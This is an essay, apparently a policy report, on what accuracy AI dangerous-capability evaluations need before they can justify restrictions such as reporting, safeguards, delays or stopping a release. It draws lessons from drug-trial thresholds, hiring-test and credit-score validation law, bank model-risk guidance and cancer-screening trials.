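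Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working paper shows how to calculate the threshold for approving a drug. It starts from even odds that the drug works. It scores the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, using American data on deaths and disability, and scores the side effects of an ineffective drug at 0.07 on the same scale. It then searches for the trial size and cut-off with the lowest expected harm, including the harm to patients from waiting for a longer trial.

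| Disease | Severity | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

For someone with pancreatic cancer, missing out on a drug that works is about ten times worse than taking one that doesn't. For someone with prostate cancer, which already had effective treatments, missing out on a drug that works is slightly less bad than taking one that doesn't. Allowing the same error rate for every disease is therefore too strict for some patients and too lax for others, and requiring the same accuracy for every AI duty would have the same problem.

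The analogy with drug trials is limited because an AI regulator can't order more frontier models, whereas Montazerhodjat and Lo could choose the size of the trial. Their best designs put between about 1,000 and 2,400 patients in each arm. Montazerhodjat and Lo also treated every drug's side effects as equally harmful, which is a reasonable simplification for drugs but would be a poor one for AI models.

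Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards from the FDA's convention to find the disease for which it would be ideal. For a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works, that disease has a severity of just 0.02 and about 17,500 patients. The same method can show how an AI rule implicitly weighs false alarms against misses. A regulator who will block a model only when 90% sure that it is dangerous is treating a needless block as nine times worse than a missed danger.

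### What are the costs for AI?

A needless delay costs the developer revenue and deprives users of the model's benefits, such as finding software flaws before attackers do. It can also help the largest companies, which can more easily afford lawyers, evaluators and months of delay. Heim and Koessler warn in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that as training gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold will catch more developers with few resources and burden them more heavily.

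False alarms also damage the regulator's credibility. After a few public mistakes, developers and courts would probably take the next flag less seriously. The harm from a false alarm may therefore include later misses.

Delay might also raise or lower the danger itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI lab that pauses and learns nothing during the pause. If the lab's computing power stays the same, the pause only adds to everyone's time exposed to a risky level of capability. If its computing power keeps growing, the lab moves through later risky stages more quickly, which can save more exposure than the pause added. In this model, a pause lowers the total risk if it starts before month 12.8 and raises it if it starts later. Real delays could be safer than the modeled ones, because developers can use the time to build safeguards.

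A miss can do harm that nobody can undo, such as deaths, and a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm from a model by multiplying the number of attempted attacks by their chance of success and the damage each success does, then subtracting the harm attackers would have done without AI. It scales the result by how widely the developer releases the model, because a model does less harm when only vetted customers can use it than when the public can, and may do more when anyone can download it.

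Under Anterola and colleagues' central assumptions, a model that could carry out a whole network intrusion would add less than $1 billion a year in cyber harm only if its developer cut effective access to about 1.5% of that under a public release. This implies that a public release would add roughly $67 billion a year. They present their inputs as illustrative guesses, and the result depends on an estimate of the annual cost of global cybercrime, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. At present, a regulator might hope to know L for cyberattacks to within a factor of ten or so, and less precisely for biology.

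### Milder consequences need weaker evidence

Each restriction has its own C_FP and C_FN, and so its own L. The following table uses invented figures for a model that would cause $10 billion of expected harm if dangerous. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence must exceed to justify each restriction over doing nothing, assuming a base rate of 5%.

| Measure | Cost if the model is safe | Net harm prevented if it is dangerous | L | Restrict if danger is more probable than | Likelihood ratio needed |
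|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File a report | $1 million | $100 million | 100 | 1.0% | 0.19 |
| Add safeguards | $100 million | $3 billion | 30 | 3.2% | 0.63 |
| Delay by three months | $1 billion | $4 billion | 4 | 20% | 4.8 |
| Stop the release | $10 billion | $9 billion | 0.9 | 53% | 21 |

If the required ratio is below 1, the base rate alone justifies the measure, so the regulator can impose it before any evaluation. A pass on the imaginary test, with a ratio of 0.11, would then be enough to lift both the reporting requirement and the safeguards. Heim and Koessler favour a similar arrangement, in which crossing a compute threshold can trigger precautionary measures that the regulator later removes if they prove unnecessary. A flag, with a ratio of 9, would justify the delay but not a stop, which requires a much higher ratio.

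Even when a flag is strong enough to justify a delay, another measure may be better, so a regulator who can choose among the measures should also compare them with each other. After a flag, the safeguards have an expected net benefit of about $900 million, compared with $600 million for the delay, while stopping the release has an expected net loss of $3.9 billion.

Reversible measures usually have a low C_FP because the regulator can correct a mistake. A three-month delay costs the developer of a safe model three months of sales instead of the whole product. Releasing a model to a few vetted customers first similarly reduces C_FN, provided the developer monitors how they use it and can still withdraw the model. Either step lets a regulator act sensibly on a test of modest validity while waiting for better evidence.

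### What if nobody knows the costs or the base rate?

All the numbers in that table are invented, and critics of the rule can fairly ask where real ones would come from. But anyone who acts on a test result has set a threshold, and any threshold implies a value of L, even if nobody has estimated it. Vickers and colleagues point out that nobody could use the test to make a decision without a threshold.

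A regulator can often decide using ranges instead of exact values. If the base rate is anywhere from 1% to 20%, following the imaginary test has the lowest expected loss for every L between 11 and 36. A regulator who put L somewhere between 15 and 30 could therefore act on the test without a more precise base rate. At L = 100, however, a pass would justify release if the base rate were 1% but not if it were 20%, so the regulator would have to narrow down the base rate or find a better test.

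*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies this approach to the larger question of how labs should divide their computing power between safety research and other work. Forecasters disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the paper runs its calculations at both 25% and 75%. Changing this probability affects the estimated level of risk more than it affects the comparison between policies, which is what a decision-maker needs.

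Regulators can also add a safety margin. If they believe models become dangerous when they can take control of 30 of the 40 machines in the network test, they might set the trigger at 25. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that companies often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents require. A larger margin also flags more safe models, so its size should depend on L too.

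### What if the possible loss is enormous?

If a miss were a million times worse than a false alarm and the base rate were 5%, the regulator could release a model only if the test missed fewer than about one in 58,000 dangerous models, with the same specificity as before. Nobody could demonstrate that with a few dozen frontier models. Under the rule, the regulator would then have to restrict every model whatever the tests found. If the loss from a miss were infinite, any nonzero probability of danger would justify any restriction.

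Some of these huge ratios come from the mistake described earlier, where the regulator enters the full cost of a disaster for any model that could contribute to one. Others come from ignoring the catastrophes that blocking a model could cause. If blocking a model might slow vaccine development or give the lead to a less careful developer, C_FP can also include a small chance of a very large loss.

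When L is still very large after these corrections, a regulator can cap one error rate instead of minimising expected cost. For example, it might require a test to miss at most 5% of dangerous models, then choose the qualifying test that raises the fewest false alarms. Drug regulators similarly cap the chance of approving an ineffective drug at 2.5%, then ask for a trial large enough to detect an effective one, usually with 80% probability.

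A cap on the miss rate keeps the test relevant and doesn't require anyone to put a number on the harm of a catastrophe. But it is easy to set the cap arbitrarily. Montazerhodjat and Lo complain that drug regulators' conventional error rates came from manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product matters much less than denying a dying patient a drug that works. A cap also doesn't account for the base rate, so it allows a larger number of dangerous models to be released when such models are common. It seems reasonable for the worst harms if the regulator sets it separately for each consequence and explains the choice.

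### Who bears the costs, and who should set the threshold?

L includes all costs, whoever pays them. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $500 million, and a dangerous release would do $50 billion of harm, for which the developer expects to pay $1 billion in damages. For society, L is 100, and nobody should release the model until it has passed the test. For the developer, L is 2, and it would expect to save money by releasing the model even after a flag. This is a serious weakness in rules that let developers set their own thresholds, as California's law and the EU's Code of Practice do.

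Members of the public would also disagree with each other. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that patients dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about a drug's side effects than shareholders who would have to pay for the lawsuits. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a weight in their formula to reflect how much each patient minds the harms of treatment. A regulator deciding for millions of people can't adjust the weight for each of them, so it has to choose a single weight and justify it.

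Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to make this choice. They recommend risk thresholds, which set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold could limit how much a model may raise the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Analysts then trace the steps from a model's abilities to that harm and work out the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Evaluators can test for that capability, which becomes the trigger.

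Other industries already have such limits. American aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Many regulators use two limits. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

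British authorities apply a similar pair of limits to the risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people when companies transport dangerous substances. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and the lower limit is 1 in a million. To apply these limits to AI, suppose that a dangerous model has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster on that scale. An untested model with a 5% chance of being dangerous then carries a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, which is unacceptable. If the model passes the imaginary test, the risk falls to about 1 in 17,000. That is between the two limits, so the developer could release the model but would have to keep adding safeguards until they were no longer worth their cost. A single test would have to catch more than 99.8% of dangerous models to bring the risk below the lower limit.

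Public bodies disagree about these limits too. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in benefits, but with a 100,000-fold spread, an AI regulator probably couldn't copy a number from elsewhere.

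Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable and companies have an incentive to produce low ones. They suggest having separate assessors estimate each stage of a biological attack, from idea to release, so that it is harder for anyone to manipulate the result. They also suggest that exceeding a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify the regulator or carry out more thorough evaluations. Neither requirement does much harm if the estimate is wrong, so a rough estimate can be good enough to trigger them.

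## What must a hiring test or a credit score show?

American employers and lenders act on tests that predict only moderately well, and neither hiring law nor credit law sets a minimum correlation. Federal guidelines have called for a statistically significant link between test scores and job performance, but only when a test excludes one group more than another. A lender can use almost any scoring system, but it can treat an applicant's age as a predictor only if it has evidence that the system predicts repayment.

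These rules are workable because employers and lenders make many similar decisions and soon learn how most of them turned out. A regulator of frontier AI will make few decisions and may wait years for an outcome. It can copy much of the way these fields check their tests, but it has less reason to base burdensome restrictions on tests this weak.

### When must an employer validate a test?

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* ties validity to a proposed use. It has no legal force of its own, but courts and agencies have drawn on its editions for decades. The current edition, from 2014, describes five sources of validity evidence: the test's content, how people arrive at their answers, how the questions relate to each other, how scores relate to outside measures such as job performance, and the consequences of testing. It sets no minimum correlation. It recommends that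 cut-offs meant to separate people who differ in some real way, such as safe and unsafe pilots, be based on data about the outcome where possible.

The legal duty to validate grew out of civil-rights law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required applicants to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to success on the job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies built on that ruling in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (EEOC, 1978), which they based partly on the psychological profession's standards.

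Suppose an employer hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The women's hiring rate is two-thirds of the men's. Under the Guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", and the employer must then validate its selection procedure or remove the disparity. An employer whose test has no such effect doesn't have to validate it.

An employer can validate a test by showing that it samples the job, as a typing test does for a typist, or that it measures a trait the job requires. A third method, the criterion study, comes closest to measuring predictive validity. The employer analyses the job, picks a measure of success such as output, errors or supervisors' ratings, and compares it with workers' test scores. The test generally counts as related to success on the job if the correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning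 that chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than one time in twenty.

Whether a correlation is statistically significant depends heavily on the size of the study. With 1,000 workers, a correlation of about 0.06 is significant, although it is too weak to be much use. With 100 workers, the correlation must be about 0.20. In a study of the 33 very large AI models that Epoch AI had counted by mid-2025, it would have to be about 0.34, so a correlation that an employer would find useful could easily fall short of significance.

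The Guidelines partly make up for this. A stronger correlation makes a test more likely to be appropriate for use, and a weak correlation from a large study can attract close review if the test has a large adverse impact. Evidence good enough to support a pass mark may not be good enough to support ranking applicants by score. An employer also can't rely on the reputation of a test or its publisher in place of evidence.

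In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court found a paper mill's study of its employment tests materially defective. The mill had compared test scores with supervisors' vague rankings of their staff. The results were statistically significant for some jobs but not others, and the study covered experienced white workers, while many applicants were young, inexperienced and not white. An AI evaluation could fail in the same way if its makers validated it on last year's chatbots and a regulator then applied it to agents that work unattended for days.

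### The Guidelines since 2025

The federal government is now trying to get rid of the Guidelines. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as they could. This kind of liability makes employers answerable for unequal effects as well as for intentional discrimination. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued in June by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they push employers to hire by race to avoid lawsuits. On this reading, an employer only has to show that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.

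The opinion's complaint about the burden of validation is relevant to AI, though much of the rest concerns discrimination law and is not. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion study. It argues that typical employers can't understand the requirements and will be less willing to try new methods. If an AI regulator demanded validation on this scale, only the largest developers and testing firms might be able to supply it.

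Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still face disparate-impact claims. Employment lawyer Christopher Patrick told SHRM, the human-resources association, that the Guidelines remained codified and that courts continued to cite them. The statute still requires a test with a disparate impact to be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".

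But agencies have begun to act on the opinion. OPM, the federal personnel office, removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules but still requires job-related, professionally developed tests. That change took effect on 31 July and has limited practical effect on private employers, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The EEOC listed rescinding the Guidelines among its plans for the coming year, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and by October it had sent a proposal to withdraw them to the White House for review (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The best-known legal standard for validating a test may therefore soon disappear from American hiring law, while the professional standard remains unchanged.

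### How well do hiring tests predict?

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research on hiring methods, and for more than two decades theirs were the usually cited estimates of how well each method predicts job performance. In 2022 Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens re-examined the evidence and produced lower estimates for most methods.

| Method | Correlation with job performance, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
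|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Most of the fall in estimated validity comes from a change in how Sackett's team corrected for applicants whom employers never hired, not from workers becoming harder to predict.

Imagine that an employer tests 1,000 applicants and hires the 200 with the highest scores. It can compare scores with performance only for those 200, whose scores are bunched together near the top. If the correlation among all 1,000 would have been 0.50, it will be only about 0.26 among the 200. This is range restriction, and the standard correction for it is

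R = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1)),

where r is the correlation among the people hired, R is the estimate for all applicants, and u is the spread (standard deviation) of applicants' scores divided by the spread among those hired. Here u is about 2.14, and the formula turns 0.26 back into 0.50. It assumes that the link between score and performance is a straight line and that performance varies equally around that line at every score.

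The correction is accurate only if u is. In many studies, employers tested current employees, whom they hadn't hired by their test scores, so the scores were usually not very restricted. But Schmidt and Hunter relied on corrections that took u from studies of applicants and applied it to current employees too. If u is 1 and an analyst uses 1.5, a correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.36. Sackett's team therefore recommended not correcting studies of current employees unless there was good evidence of how restricted the scores were.

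In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth objected in 2023 that existing staff had also passed some kind of selection, so omitting the correction can make tests look worse than they are. The disagreement may be hard to settle, because many old studies didn't record how applicants' scores were distributed. In 2024, Sackett and other colleagues looked only at studies from this century, and their estimate for cognitive ability tests fell to 0.22.

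All these figures also include a correction for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings, so the correlations employers observed were lower still. Under the *Standards*, researchers should report results both with and without such adjustments. An AI regulator should require the same, since a developer could otherwise make a test look much stronger or weaker by choosing a convenient value of u.

### From a correlation to a share of correct flags

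H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell showed in 1939 that a hiring test can be very useful to an employer even if its scores have a correlation of only 0.3 with job performance. Their tables give the share of new hires who will succeed, given that correlation, the share of applicants who could do the job well, and the share of applicants the employer hires.

Suppose half of 1,000 applicants would do well and the employer needs 100 of them. It would get about 50 good workers by picking at random, and about 71 by picking the top 100 scorers on a test that has a correlation of 0.3 with job performance. The test helps less when the employer has to hire a larger share of the applicants. If it has to hire 900 of the 1,000, the share of good workers rises only from 50% to 52%.

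The same calculation is less encouraging for a regulator looking for a rare danger. Suppose each AI model has a true level of danger and a test score, and that the two follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning roughly that both form bell curves and rise together along a straight line. The most dangerous 5% of models count as positive, and the regulator flags the 5% with the highest scores. In a bell curve, the top 5% lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so

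share of flags that are right = P(score > 1.645 and danger > 1.645) / 0.05,

with both quantities in standard deviations from their averages. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of a flag.

| Correlation | Share of flags that are right | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 14% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 6.1 |
| 0.7 | 39% | 12 |
| 0.9 | 64% | 33 |

The correlation has to reach about 0.8 before half the flags are right. The regulator flags as many models as are dangerous, so the second column also shows the share of dangerous models that get flagged. At a correlation of 0.5, the regulator misses about three-quarters of the dangerous models.

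The earlier example used invented figures to compare the harm done by different restrictions. In it, a three-month delay required a likelihood ratio above 4.8, and stopping a release required one above 21. If 5% of models are flagged, those ratios correspond to correlations of about 0.43 and 0.82. A test that predicts as well as a structured interview would fall just short of justifying the delay, and no hiring method has a correlation close to the one needed to justify stopping a release.

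The regulator could catch more dangerous models by lowering the cut-off, but with a weak test it would also flag many safe ones. With a correlation of 0.5, it would have to flag about 108 of 200 models to catch nine of the ten dangerous ones, and 99 of those flagged would be safe. The imaginary test from the earlier example catches nine by flagging only 28, but this requires a correlation of nearly 0.9, far higher than that of any test employers use.

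Real models may not fit the bell curves. A test of the one skill that separates dangerous models from safe ones could do better near the cut-off than its overall correlation suggests. But range restriction is a reason to expect worse. A test validated on everything from small, old models to the newest ones can show a high correlation fairly easily, because the models differ so much. If the correlation is 0.9 across all models but frontier models' scores vary only half as much, the correlation among frontier models is about 0.72, and those are the models the regulator has to tell apart.

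### What does a credit score have to prove?

Credit scores are also useful without being especially accurate. In 2007, the Federal Reserve described their basic purpose as separating loans more likely to be repaid from those less likely to be, while accepting that even the best-rated loan might default. Tobias Berg, Valentin Burg, Ana Gombović and Manju Puri studied about a quarter of a million purchases on credit from a German online shop. Given one customer who defaulted and one who paid, the credit bureau's score ranked the pair correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

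US law defines a good scoring system in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a set of rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. To count as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", a system must meet four conditions:

1. It uses data that compare creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
2. Its makers developed it to evaluate creditworthiness for the legitimate business interests of the lender that uses it.
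3. They developed and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as necessary to keep its predictive ability.

None of these requirements sets a minimum accuracy, and meeting them allows a lender less than the title suggests. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* explains that a qualifying system can use an applicant's age to predict repayment, as long as it doesn't count old age against anyone aged 62 or over. A system that doesn't qualify is still legal, as the compliance site BankersOnline points out, but the law treats it as "judgmental", like a loan officer's opinion. The lender may then consider age only to assess another factor in creditworthiness, such as whether the applicant's income will stop at retirement.

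A lender must revalidate its system often enough to meet professional statistical standards, but the CFPB doesn't specify how often that is. To check a system, the CFPB suggests that the lender look at how many borrowers in each score band fell behind on payments, or compare recent applicants with the people on whom it validated the system to see whether the population has changed.

A lender may also use someone else's system. If it can't validate the system on its own customers at first, it must do so once it has enough of them. Under the CFPB's rules, a system that fails this test loses its special status for that lender, even if it works well for others.

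Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026, but the four conditions remain. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the new version removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that harmed a protected group, and states that the Act doesn't recognise such liability. Lenders therefore face less legal risk from a poorly validated factor that unintentionally excludes one group more than another. A lawsuit in federal court in Washington seeks to overturn the new rule, the National Consumer Law Center reports.

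For mortgages, whoever makes a credit score compulsory can be responsible for validating it. Before requiring a credit score model's scores, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy home loans from lenders, must put the model through a validation and approval process under rules from their regulator, FHFA. An AI agency would have a similar duty if it wrote somebody else's benchmark into law.

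### How do bank regulators check predictions?

From 2011, American banks followed SR 11-7, a supervisory letter that covered all kinds of statistical models and called for a review of each at least once a year. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdraws separate 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

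The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends "outcomes analysis", in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what happened. It advises banks to start with a clear statement of what a model is for, to do further analysis before using it for anything else, and to let independent experts challenge it. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it, but should then limit its use or monitor it more closely.

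The Federal Reserve states that this guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are too new and changing too fast. Bank regulators have decades of experience with statistical models, but they chose not to extend these principles to the systems that AI regulators have to judge.

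The international Basel rules are stricter. They let a bank calculate how much capital it must hold from its own estimates of how many borrowers will default, if its supervisor approves. These estimates have direct legal force, and the bank has a reason to make them too low, much as an AI developer has a reason to report a low estimate of danger. To qualify, a bank needs at least three years' experience with broadly similar ratings, and it must generally base its default estimates on at least five years of data.

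The bank then compares its estimates with actual defaults for each grade of borrower at least once a year. If it expects 20 of 1,000 borrowers to default, and defaults are independent, the actual number would usually be between about 11 and 29. Recessions make many borrowers default together, so the sensible range is wider. If 40 default, the bank has to explain why, and if defaults keep exceeding the estimate, it must raise the estimate. The latest version of the Basel rules also limits how much a bank can gain from using its own models. Once the limit is fully in force, the bank's risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, can't fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard formulas would give. The EU began phasing in this floor in January 2025.

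Banks have some portfolios with almost no defaults, such as loans to governments or large, safe companies. Katja Pluto and Dirk Tasche proposed a cautious method for these in 2005. If none of 100 similar borrowers has defaulted, the bank uses the highest default rate reasonably compatible with that record, about 3% at 95% confidence, rather than zero. These portfolios are the closest banking comes to the problem of frontier AI, and the method handles them by using a safety margin in place of evidence of accuracy.

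### The applicants who never got a loan

Lenders face a version of the employer's range restriction. Regulation B calls for data on creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, but a lender's own records show repayment only for the applicants it accepted. Lenders use a process called reject inference to estimate whether the people they turned down would have repaid.

One method gives extra weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants. Suppose a lender approved 20 of 100 applicants with similar scores, and two of the 20 defaulted. If each of the 20 counts as five applicants, the lender would expect ten defaults among the 100. But if its staff approved those 20 because they had steady jobs, the other 80 might have defaulted at a rate of 20%, which would bring the total to 18. David Hand and William Henley argued in 1993 that a lender can't use data on its accepted borrowers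 to tell these cases apart without making assumptions it can't check. Jonathan Crook and John Banasik later tested reject inference with data from a lender that had accepted nearly everyone, and found little benefit.

Collecting new data is a better remedy. A lender can look up how rejected applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere, or it can approve a small random sample of the people it would normally reject and accept the extra losses to learn how they repay.

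An AI regulator couldn't release a random sample of models that it thinks might help someone make a biological weapon. It might still learn something from comparable open-weight models already in circulation, as a lender learns from other lenders' loans. A limited release to monitored customers would also provide some data on outcomes, but those customers are less likely than the public to do harm.

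How much evidence the regulator loses depends on what the flag triggers. If a flagged developer only has to file a report, the model still goes into use and people can see what happens. Extra safeguards hide part of what would have happened without them, and blocking the release hides nearly all of it. Reporting duties are therefore a good first step, because they let the regulator check the test's predictions before attaching stricter requirements to it.

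### What carries over to AI?

Weak correlations can be useful even to someone making a single decision, because the rule for weighing false alarms against misses still applies. A weak flag can therefore justify a safeguard that imposes little burden.

A lender that makes thousands of decisions is protected from bad luck, since a few surprising defaults hardly matter among 100,000 loans. It can also measure how weak its score is and fix it, because missed payments start to appear within months. An AI regulator deciding about one dangerous model has no such averaging, and if nobody has compared the evaluation with later harm, it can't tell whether the correlation is 0.3 or 0.7. Under the invented figures used earlier, a correlation of 0.7 would comfortably justify a delay, but 0.3 would be too weak.

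Some of the procedures don't need large samples. An agency can state what each evaluation will be used for, including the consequence it can trigger, and ask for evidence about that use. If the agency had validated a cyber test only for deciding which models to examine more closely, it would need new evidence before using the test to block a release. Similarly, evidence that supports using a hiring test with a pass mark may not support using it to rank applicants.

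Scheduled revalidation also carries over to AI evaluations, though a regulator of rare catastrophes mostly won't have the outcomes needed to check score bands. Comparing new applicants with the old population doesn't require outcomes, so a regulator could adapt that check by asking whether a new model resembles the ones on which researchers validated the test. For example, it could ask whether the model uses the same kinds of tools or works on its own for about as long. If the model differs, the old evidence may no longer apply, and the regulator can find that out before anyone gets hurt. Because models change quickly, it's probably better to run this check for each new generation than once a year.

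Regulation B also sensibly lets a lender keep using a test that fails revalidation, but withdraws the permission that depended on the test's validity. An AI evaluation that stopped predicting could likewise still inform the regulator's questions to developers, but lose its power to stop a release until someone repaired it.

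## What must a medical screening test show?

A hiring test or a credit score only has to predict an outcome, but a health service deciding whether to screen healthy people for a disease also needs to know that screening makes them better off. Early detection helps only if doctors can then do something useful about the disease. The best evidence of benefit is a randomised trial that follows tens of thousands of people for years.

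Drug regulators sometimes can't wait that long. American law lets them approve a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure of benefit, then withdraw approval if the benefit doesn't appear. An AI regulator could borrow more from this arrangement than from the screening trials, since nobody can randomise thousands of frontier models.

### The 1968 criteria

In 1968 the World Health Organization published ten principles by J. M. G. Wilson and Gunnar Jungner for deciding whether to screen for a disease. Doctors were testing more people who felt well, and *Half a Century of Wilson & Jungner* describes a growing awareness that such "deceptively easy" tests could cause harm without any benefit. The International Society for Neonatal Screening still uses the principles as its framework, according to the *ISNS General Guidelines for Neonatal Bloodspot Screening 2025*.

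Only two of the ten criteria concern the test itself, which should be suitable and acceptable to the people who take it. Three concern the disease, which should be an important health problem, have a recognisable early stage, and develop in a way doctors understand. Three more require an accepted treatment, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. Under the last two, the cost should be reasonable relative to total medical spending, and screening should continue beyond one round.

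Later versions of the screening principles put even less weight on the test. Mark Dobrow and colleagues condensed 367 published principles into 12, and *Evolving Principles for Oral Squamous Cell Carcinoma Screening Programs* notes that the emphasis had moved to running the programme, including quality assurance, data systems and economic evaluation. Even an accurate test achieves little if nobody follows up the people who test positive.

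A regulator applying these principles to the simulated network test would need an accurate score, a safeguard that prevents break-ins, and a settled policy on which scores trigger that safeguard.

### Why finding more disease proves little

Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 whatever doctors do. If symptoms send him to a doctor at 67, he survives for three years after diagnosis. If a screening test finds the cancer at 62, he survives for eight years after diagnosis, but he still dies at 70. An apparent gain in survival that comes only from earlier diagnosis is called lead-time bias.

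Overdiagnosis is the detection of a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. It differs from a false positive because the patient has the disease. Doctors usually can't tell which patients could have gone without treatment. Suppose 100 people have a dangerous cancer and 40 of them are alive five years after diagnosis. If screening also finds 100 harmless cancers, 140 of the 200 patients will be alive after five years. The five-year survival rate rises from 40% to 70%, even though the same 60 people die.

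A randomised trial can avoid both errors by comparing deaths among everyone offered the test with deaths among similar people who weren't. The result then doesn't depend on when doctors made diagnoses or how many they made.

Similar errors are possible with AI. A developer might boast that its evaluation flagged a dangerous model eight months before anyone misused it, but the warning prevented no harm if nobody acted on it before the misuse. A test might also correctly flag a dangerous model that nobody would ever have used to do harm. Restricting that model would have the usual drawbacks without preventing any harm.

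### What three large trials found

AI support helped radiologists find more breast cancers in a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. In one randomly chosen group, AI software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. In the other, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

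The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and usually before the next screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That is 12% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, narrowly ruling out the 20% increase that the researchers had designed the trial to exclude. They did not report whether fewer women died.

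The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, while about 82 and 93 interval cancers appeared later. So the AI group had 76 more cancers at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. The next screening would probably have caught some of the extra cancers, and others may have been harmless. Either kind raises the measured sensitivity, which counts only the cancers known so far. But sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. This is evidence against overdiagnosis as the main explanation.

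About 30% of the positive results in the AI group were correct, close to the 32% for the imaginary AI test, although only about 0.8% of the women had cancer. Mammography's likelihood ratio of about 54 makes up for the low base rate. A health service can accept that 70% of positive results are wrong because a positive result leads first to more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, and doctors don't start chemotherapy based on a mammogram alone.

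There is evidence that prostate screening reduces deaths from prostate cancer. In a trial that began in 1993, researchers offered some men repeated blood tests for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that can indicate prostate cancer. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 162,236 men in eight countries after a median of 23 years. In the screening group, 1.4% of men died from prostate cancer, compared with 1.6% of the other men, a reduction of 13%. Screening prevented one death from prostate cancer for every 456 men invited.

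Screening also led to about 12 extra diagnoses for each death it prevented. Many of those men had cancers that would never have troubled them, and treatment can cause incontinence and impotence. Whether screening is worthwhile for a man depends on how many needless diagnoses he would accept to avoid one death, which is his loss ratio. The trial results can't determine that ratio for him or for a government. Finland took part in the trial but still had no national prostate cancer screening programme when the results came out, according to Tampere University.

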